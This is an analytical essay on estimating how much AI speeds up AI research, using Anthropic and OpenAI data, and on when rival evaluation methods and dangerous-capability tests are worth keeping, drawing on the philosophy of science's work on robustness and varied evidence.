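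Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree. In a simple economic model where a 1% increase in code raises research output by a third of a percent, eight times as much code doubles research output (8^(1/3) = 2).

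Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and that code written by Claude was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four.

These figures can all be roughly right without matching. A person who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The speed-up should therefore be smaller for a researcher's whole output than for individual tasks, and smaller still for the company's rate of progress.

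Anthropic's automation index measures who does the work instead of how fast it goes. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, repeats the 26% figure. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a share of work can't be converted into a speed. If Claude did a quarter of the tasks but people still did the slowest ones, research might hardly speed up.

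Company revenue depends on customers rather than on tests or staff opinions. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But he points out that Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Combined growth can therefore speed up even if each company grows at a constant rate. For example, if OpenAI starts with revenue of 20 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and Anthropic starts with 5 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second.

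### What a decision-maker can take from the disagreement

Three possible sources of error recur here, and methods that share one can agree and still be wrong.

| Method | Result | Favours well-specified tasks | Relies on self-report | Relies on the developer's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's staff polls | 12 times | No | Yes | Yes |
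| Merged code at Anthropic | 8 times | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's automation index | 26% | No | Ratings by its own models | Yes |
| OpenAI's task records | 23% to 46% | Less than benchmarks | No | Yes |
| METR's 2025 trial | 19% slower | No | No | No |

METR reported that its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. This gives some support to the index, because people's opinions and benchmark scores are prone to different errors. But the opinions and scores both came from Anthropic, and METR knew how the company interpreted its own data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between two unconnected groups.

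OpenAI's records help reduce the bias towards well-specified tasks, and counts of code avoid self-report. Dependence on the developer is much harder to remove, because only the developer has the unreleased models and the records of its own research. Only the randomised trial in the table avoids all three problems, but it tested models from early 2025.

The disagreement hardly matters for some decisions, such as how often to test for dangerous abilities. To see the same amount of progress between tests, a developer that used to test every six months would have to test every 4.6 months at 1.3 times the old pace, every three months at twice the pace, and every two months at three times the pace. Testing would need to be more frequent at any plausible speed, and a two-month schedule would be frequent enough for all of them.

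The evidence doesn't settle whether a rule that applies only once AI has more than doubled the pace of progress is triggered, because the plausible values lie on both sides of that threshold. More benchmark scores would narrow the interval for the slope but wouldn't show how much of the increase came from AI. Anthropic could presume that it has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did with its first "High" label in cybersecurity. Waiting for a sustained doubling would make sense only if the extra safeguards were very burdensome, because at twice the old pace, six months of waiting brings a year's worth of progress.

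## Whether rival methods are worth keeping

In 2026 Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, while the company's staff estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive. A developer paying for several measurements like these might prefer to keep only the best one. Whether that is wise depends on what a second method would add when it agrees with the main one and when it doesn't.

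### What agreement is worth

Suppose two methods measure the same quantity, each has errors with variance σ² (the square of the standard error), and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging two methods halves the variance. If the correlation is 0.9, averaging reduces it by only 5%. Adding more methods of the same kind hardly helps, because the variance of the average of *k* methods is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*, which never falls below ρσ². Here σ² is the error variance of each method and ρ is the correlation between any two. With a correlation of 0.9, even a hundred methods would reduce the variance by less than 10%.

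Methods with correlated errors also agree when they are wrong. At a correlation of 0.9, the typical gap between two results is only 0.45σ, so both can be far from the truth and still look consistent.

A less precise method needs more independence to be useful. If its errors are *k* times as large as the main method's, it should get a positive weight in the average only if ρ, the correlation between the two methods' errors, is below 1/*k*. For example, a rival with errors twice as large and a correlation of 0.5 adds nothing.

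The formula covers only errors that vary around the true value. If both methods read two units too high, their average will too, and the agreement between them won't reveal the error.

### Robust results

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving or measuring it. He asks researchers to find out under what conditions the result holds and to explain the cases where it fails, not just to count agreements.

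Wimsatt's argument for independent routes comes from reliability engineering. If an argument has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, all ten are right only 60% of the time. But if three independent arguments of this kind support the same conclusion, the chance that all three contain an error is only 6%.

The standard example comes from the physicist Jean Perrin, who argued in the early twentieth century that atoms and molecules are real because very different experiments gave consistent values for Avogadro's number. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, lists the methods as Brownian motion (the jiggling of small particles in a fluid), alpha decay, X-ray diffraction, blackbody radiation and electrochemistry. It is hard to think of one mistake that would distort all their results by the same amount.

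Perrin's methods also agreed on a number, which is less likely to happen by chance than agreement on a yes or no. Two random picks from 100 possible values match 1% of the time, compared with half the time for random picks between "pass" and "fail". So when a model passes two safety tests, the agreement between them is much weaker evidence than Perrin had.

Methods can also agree because they share errors. Wimsatt describes twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of organisms over others. Biologists who disagreed about the idea had built them, yet almost all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles and found a strong effect. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which weakened group selection in the models. Every model made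 at least three of them. Because of these shared errors, the twelve models together provided little more evidence than one would have.

AI evaluators can make the same mistake if they count test suites, because ten suites that use the same harness or AI grader may share its faults.

### Agreement between unreliable instruments

An evaluator often doesn't know whether a test works at all. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model this by supposing that an instrument is perfectly reliable with probability *r*. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability *a* whatever the truth is.

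In the simplest case, the instrument tests a hypothesis directly. After one positive report, a researcher can use the same instrument again or try an independent one with the same *r* and *a*. The table shows how probable the hypothesis becomes if it started at 50% and every report is positive.

| Chance that an instrument is reliable, *r* | Chance that a randomiser reports "yes", *a* | After one report | After a second from the same instrument | After a second from another instrument |
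|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | 69% | 88% | 84% |
| 50% | 90% | 68% | 69% | 82% |

A second instrument usually helps more, but not in the middle row. There the researcher began with little trust in the instrument, and a randomiser would seldom give a positive report twice, so two positive reports from the same instrument are good evidence that it works. Bovens and Hartmann show that, in general, a second instrument is better only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is less than one half.

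A second instrument is therefore always better if a useless one would return "yes" more than half the time. This condition holds for a saturated test, because nearly every model passes it, with or without the dangerous ability. It also holds for a rule-out evaluation with a bad harness, because nearly every model fails it. In both cases, as in the bottom row, repeating the test adds almost nothing.

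Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report from the same instrument can reduce confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50% and predicts two separate effects, each with a probability of 30% if the hypothesis is true and 5% if it is false. The instrument has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives positive reports at random 80% of the time. A positive report of one effect raises the probability of the hypothesis to 56%, but a positive report of the other then lowers it to 53%, because an instrument that reports two unlikely effects is probably unreliable. An evaluator should be similarly suspicious of an AI grader that marks every hard task as a success.

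These results depend on how unreliable instruments behave. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that varied evidence regains its advantage if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. A biased instrument would give the same answer again, so in the table's top row a second report from it would leave the probability at 75%. Systematic bias is closer to how test suites fail, since a task with a wrong answer key rejects the same correct solution every time.

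### When the methods disagree

Stegenga accepts that agreement between independent methods is valuable, but argues that scientists seldom get it. More often the methods disagree, and then the problem comes from having several of them.

Stegenga's example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians believed it needed close contact, because outbreaks didn't spread over long distances and staff rarely caught it unless they had given patients close care. Many virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air. They pointed to mathematical models, some animal studies, and a grounded aircraft on which one passenger had infected many others. Health authorities had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. The British guidance of 2007 appealed to the "balance of evidence", but Stegenga notes that it didn't explain how to balance such different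 kinds of studies.

Some of the results were about different things. A researcher can relate a clinical pattern, an animal experiment and a model of sneeze droplets to the same hypothesis only by making further assumptions, which may be doubtful. AI evaluators have this problem when they compare a benchmark's slope with a staff survey.

Bayes' rule can combine different kinds of evidence. For each result, it multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by how many times more probable that result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In a chapter of Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, Stegenga objects that researchers often can't work out these probabilities. For example, nobody knows how likely the aircraft outbreak would have been if influenza spread only by contact.

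This is a strong objection to the idea that more methods always bring more certainty, but a weaker reason to drop them. Before the dispute over influenza, someone with only clinical experience would have felt more confident without being better informed. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022), a reply to Stegenga from clinical research, defends agreement as a goal for scientists even when they don't yet have it. For example, in the dispute over the Planck constant, disagreement between two silicon results led researchers to remeasure the isotopes.

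A second method can also help even if the results aren't combined. Stegenga describes how researchers can make one method's result more secure by using another method to check an assumption behind it. When OpenAI's engineers reviewed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they tested the assumption that a model that fails a task can't do it, and found it false for many tasks. Their review didn't produce a rival estimate of any model's ability.

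### One good method against several poor ones

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, challenges the value of agreement between methods. Many defences of it depend on the assumption that, once we know whether a claim is true, one method's result gives no further information about another's. Hudson argues that a researcher could seemingly meet this condition by repeating an experiment with a trivial change, such as running it a day later. He considers it absurd that support for the claim would then climb towards its maximum without any serious new work.

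Hudson is right that a trivial change shouldn't count as a new method. But the repeated runs usually aren't independent, even if we hold the truth of the claim fixed, because they share the experiment's faults. A biased apparatus will probably give the same wrong answer tomorrow. Hudson himself suggests such common causes as a diagnosis. His objection works against a careless definition of independence, but it leaves open whether methods with different faults are valuable.

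Independence isn't enough if the methods are bad. If three independent methods each give the right answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 65% of the time. At 40% each, the vote is right only 35% of the time.

Hudson's earlier book, *Seeing Things*, went further and recommended relying on the single most reliable method. Stegenga, reviewing it in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, defends using varied evidence instead. He imagines a small randomised trial finding that a drug cuts the risk of death by 2%, while ten large observational studies find that it raises the risk by 1%. Randomised trials are usually the more reliable method, but a doctor would be unwise to ignore the ten observational studies.

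Both positions are partly right. Suppose one method has a standard error of 1, five others have standard errors of 3, and all the errors are independent. A simple average of the six has a standard error of 1.13, which is worse than using the best method alone. Weighting each method by its precision reduces the standard error to 0.80. Following Hudson's advice is therefore better than weighting all the methods equally, but worse than weighting them by precision.

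Choosing those weights requires knowing how good the methods are, and evaluators often learn this only by checking them against cases with known answers. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of testing a dating technique on artefacts with dates carved into them. Evaluators could similarly check a new rule-out test on older models whose abilities are well understood. They shouldn't adjust the new test until it matches the old test, because the two would then agree even where the old test was wrong.

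### Choosing the welcome answer

A developer with several tests can also cite whichever one gives the result it wants. Suppose five independent tests each wrongly clear 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. The effect of having five tests depends on the rule for using them.

| Rule | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the model if any test clears it | 41% | 0.001% |
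| Flag the model if any test flags it | 0.001% | 41% |
| Flag the model if at least two tests flag it | 0.05% | 8% |

A developer who picks the most reassuring of the five tests after seeing the results is following the rule in the top row, and would miss four times as many dangerous models as a developer with a single test. With the rule in the bottom row, the same five tests produce fewer errors of both kinds than any one of them alone.

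Developers should set a rule for handling disagreements between tests before they see the results. The rule should specify which test takes priority in each range of scores, how large a disagreement has to be before it counts, and what the developer will do until someone explains the disagreement. The Japan Meteorological Agency's worst-case tsunami warning follows a rule of this kind.

A rule made in advance can be wrong too, so a developer should be able to change it, as Anthropic did with its warning level for virus protocols. But the change should apply only to later models, and the developer should publish its reasons.

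The table assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which is true of few real sets of tests. If the five tests always gave the same result, every rule would miss 10% of dangerous models and flag 10% of safe ones, so the choice of rule wouldn't matter. The developer would also be paying for four tests that add no information.

### Keeping a method that looks inferior

So far the rival method has been running alongside the main one. It is often harder to decide whether to keep funding a method that seems to have lost.

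The philosopher Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) that scientists should actively maintain several systems of practice in a field. Nobody can predict which one will succeed, so keeping several guards against the failure of any one. Different systems also suit different purposes, and their users can borrow from one another and compete. Chang thinks that chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release, too soon. The theory had explained why metals resemble each other, a question that its successor did not address.

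Chang argues persuasively about what may be lost when a method is discarded, but doesn't say how much a funder should spend to keep it. Philip Kitcher addressed that in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), where he examined how a community should divide its researchers between methods if each extra person adds less than the one before.

Suppose ten researchers can use a method with up to a 60% chance of solving a problem or a rival with up to a 40% chance. The first researcher on a method brings it to half its maximum chance, and each further researcher halves the remaining gap. If all ten use the better method, they have a 60% chance of success. If six use it and four use the rival, the chance that at least one method works is 74%, assuming the methods succeed or fail independently. Moving the four researchers lowers the better method's chance by only about one point.

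Researchers who only want to use the most promising method won't volunteer to work on a rival. Kitcher noticed that the desire for credit can lead some researchers to try it anyway. Suppose a method has a 60% chance of success and the ten people working on it would share the credit equally. Each expects 6% of the credit, while the first person to switch to a rival with a 20% chance of success expects 20%. AI developers also have little reason to choose an alternative, because each has reason to report the benchmark that everyone else reports. A funder or government may have to pay for alternative benchmarks.

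Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models how a group can abandon the better of two options by mistake. Researchers repeatedly choose between the options, see their own results and those of their contacts, and update their beliefs. When everyone sees all the results, the group learns faster, but a run of bad luck can persuade all of them at once to drop the better option. After that, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

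In a simpler version, an established method succeeds 50% of the time, and a new one has a true success rate of 60%. Five researchers each try the new method ten times and drop it if it succeeds fewer than five times.

| How they judge the new method | Chance that a given researcher drops it | Chance that all five drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses only their own ten trials | 17% | 0.01% |
| All use the pooled 50 trials | 6% | 6% |

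Sharing makes each researcher less likely to be wrong, but when they are wrong, they are all wrong together. Zollman's real-world example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, and most researchers neglected the idea for about three decades, although bacteria do cause most ulcers.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general this is in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limited communication helps only in a small range of conditions, when the problem is hard because there are few researchers, little data or only a small difference between the options. The simple version is consistent with this. If the new method succeeds 70% of the time instead of 60%, the chance that pooled data mislead all five falls from 6% to 0.1%, and keeping the group divided would then mostly delay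 its progress.

Their result suggests different policies for different evaluations. Anyone comparing two benchmarks for ranking models has thousands of scores and can drop the worse benchmark quickly. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have few models near a threshold and few organisations doing the work, and they rarely find out whether a reassuring result was correct. These conditions put them in the hard region, where early agreement on one method is riskiest. They can avoid this risk and still share results if someone keeps using the less popular method, because new data can then reopen the question.

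Zollman's diversity is also meant to be temporary. If the evidence keeps accumulating against a method, the group should eventually stop using it.

### What a rival method has to offer

A rival method can help an evaluator by exposing errors in the main method or by measuring something where the main method can't.

A rival method can expose another method's errors only if it does not share them, so evaluators should look for differences in how the two could fail. A cybersecurity test and a biology test cover different subjects but may rely on the same harness, and so share its faults. A written exam and a laboratory trial of the same biological task are closer in subject but share fewer faults.

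A rival method can extend a suite's range without being very precise. The suite of 100 equally hard items described earlier has a standard error of 0.20 units of ability for a system that scores 50%, and 1.23 for one that scores 99%. Suppose a rival has a standard error of 0.80 at both levels, and its errors are independent of the suite's. Combining the two reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.19 in the middle of the range, but from 1.23 to 0.67 at the top. Someone who compared the methods only in the middle would have dropped the rival before systems reached the top, where it helps more.

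Evaluators should start using a rival method before the main one fails. Linking the two methods' results requires systems that both can measure, and evaluators need time to find the faults in an unfamiliar method. Starting early matters less when no one needs a quick answer. The later thermometers were still worth having even though they exposed Wedgwood's errors only after his death, but a developer may have only weeks before a release.

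The result must also be able to change a decision. Suppose that 1% of the models that pass a developer's main safety check are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 100 units of harm. Adding safeguards prevents that harm but has drawbacks equal to 2 units. Safeguards are worth adding only if the probability of danger is above 2%, so the developer normally releases these models without them.

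A second test flags 60% of the dangerous models that passed the first, and 10% of the safe ones. A flag raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 1% to 5.7%, so the developer adds safeguards. On average, the test prevents 0.60 units of harm per model and leads to 0.21 units of spending on safeguards. It is worth running if it costs less than the difference, 0.39 units per model.

If the second test shared most of the main one's blind spots, it might flag only 15% of those dangerous models. A flag would then raise the probability to 1.5%, and the developer would still release the model, so the test would have no value for this decision.

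A rival method is worth keeping if it has different errors or a different range, gives results in time, and could change what somebody does. An evaluator can drop a method that fails to meet any one of these conditions, unless using it occasionally takes little effort and guards against having misjudged it.

### A saturated benchmark

A benchmark on which the best models score 98% no longer meets these conditions for ranking those models or ruling out a danger, though it may still meet them for other purposes.

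Small models that run on phones or laptops may score between 30% and 80% on a saturated benchmark, a range in which it measures ability well. If a developer withdraws an old model, its score on a shared benchmark may also be the only way to place it on a newer scale. This requires scores from before the benchmark saturated, so evaluators should keep the original items and harness as well as the table of results.

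A benchmark that is nearly useless for measuring gains can still detect lost abilities, because a score near the ceiling has plenty of room to fall. Developers sometimes damage a skill when they train a model to refuse harmful requests or compress it to make it cheaper. If the score on 1,000 items falls from 98% to 90%, the drop is more than seven standard errors. A random sample of 100 items would usually detect a loss that large at a tenth of the cost, though it would probably miss a fall from 98% to 96%.

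These uses justify running the benchmark cheaply and reporting its results separately, but not including it in an average of capability scores or a list of safety tests a model has taken, where it makes the evidence look stronger without adding information.

### A human trial beside automated tests

Uplift trials with human participants are prone to different errors than automated tests, and they can still be informative after models have passed every question. A laboratory trial can show whether people manage to use the model's advice, which a question set can't. But the two methods may share some faults. If participants get only a plain chat window, the trial will understate what people could do with better tools, just as an automated test with a plain harness would.

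The trial's weaknesses are precision and speed. With 153 novices, it could not rule out that AI doubled their success at laboratory tasks. Ruling that out would have taken roughly three times as many participants, assuming the same estimated effect. If a trial takes nine months and the automated tests go from informative to saturated in four months, the developer has to start the trial while models are still failing those tests.

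It makes sense to run automated tests on every model and reserve trials for when scores begin to rise. The developer could agree on a rule like this beforehand:

| Automated tests | Human trial | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the cut-off | None needed yet | Release without extra safeguards |
| Rising but still below | Begin now | Release without extra safeguards, and set a date for the trial result |
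| Above the cut-off | Rules out a dangerous level of help | Release without extra safeguards until a more capable model replaces this one |
| Above the cut-off | Too imprecise, or not finished | Presume the capability and add safeguards |
| Below the cut-off | Finds a dangerous level of help | Add safeguards and look for the fault in the automated tests |

The fourth row gives the developer a reason to pay for a large enough trial, because a small one can't justify removing the safeguards. Without that row, an inconclusive trial might count as reassurance. The bottom row prevents the developer from using a low automated score to dismiss an unwelcome finding from a trial with people.

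A trial result also goes out of date. If a new model scores the same as the old one on saturated automated tests, that doesn't show that the old model's trial result applies to the new one. The developer needs a test that can still separate the two models, or a smaller trial that compares them directly. Without either, the new model belongs in the fourth row.
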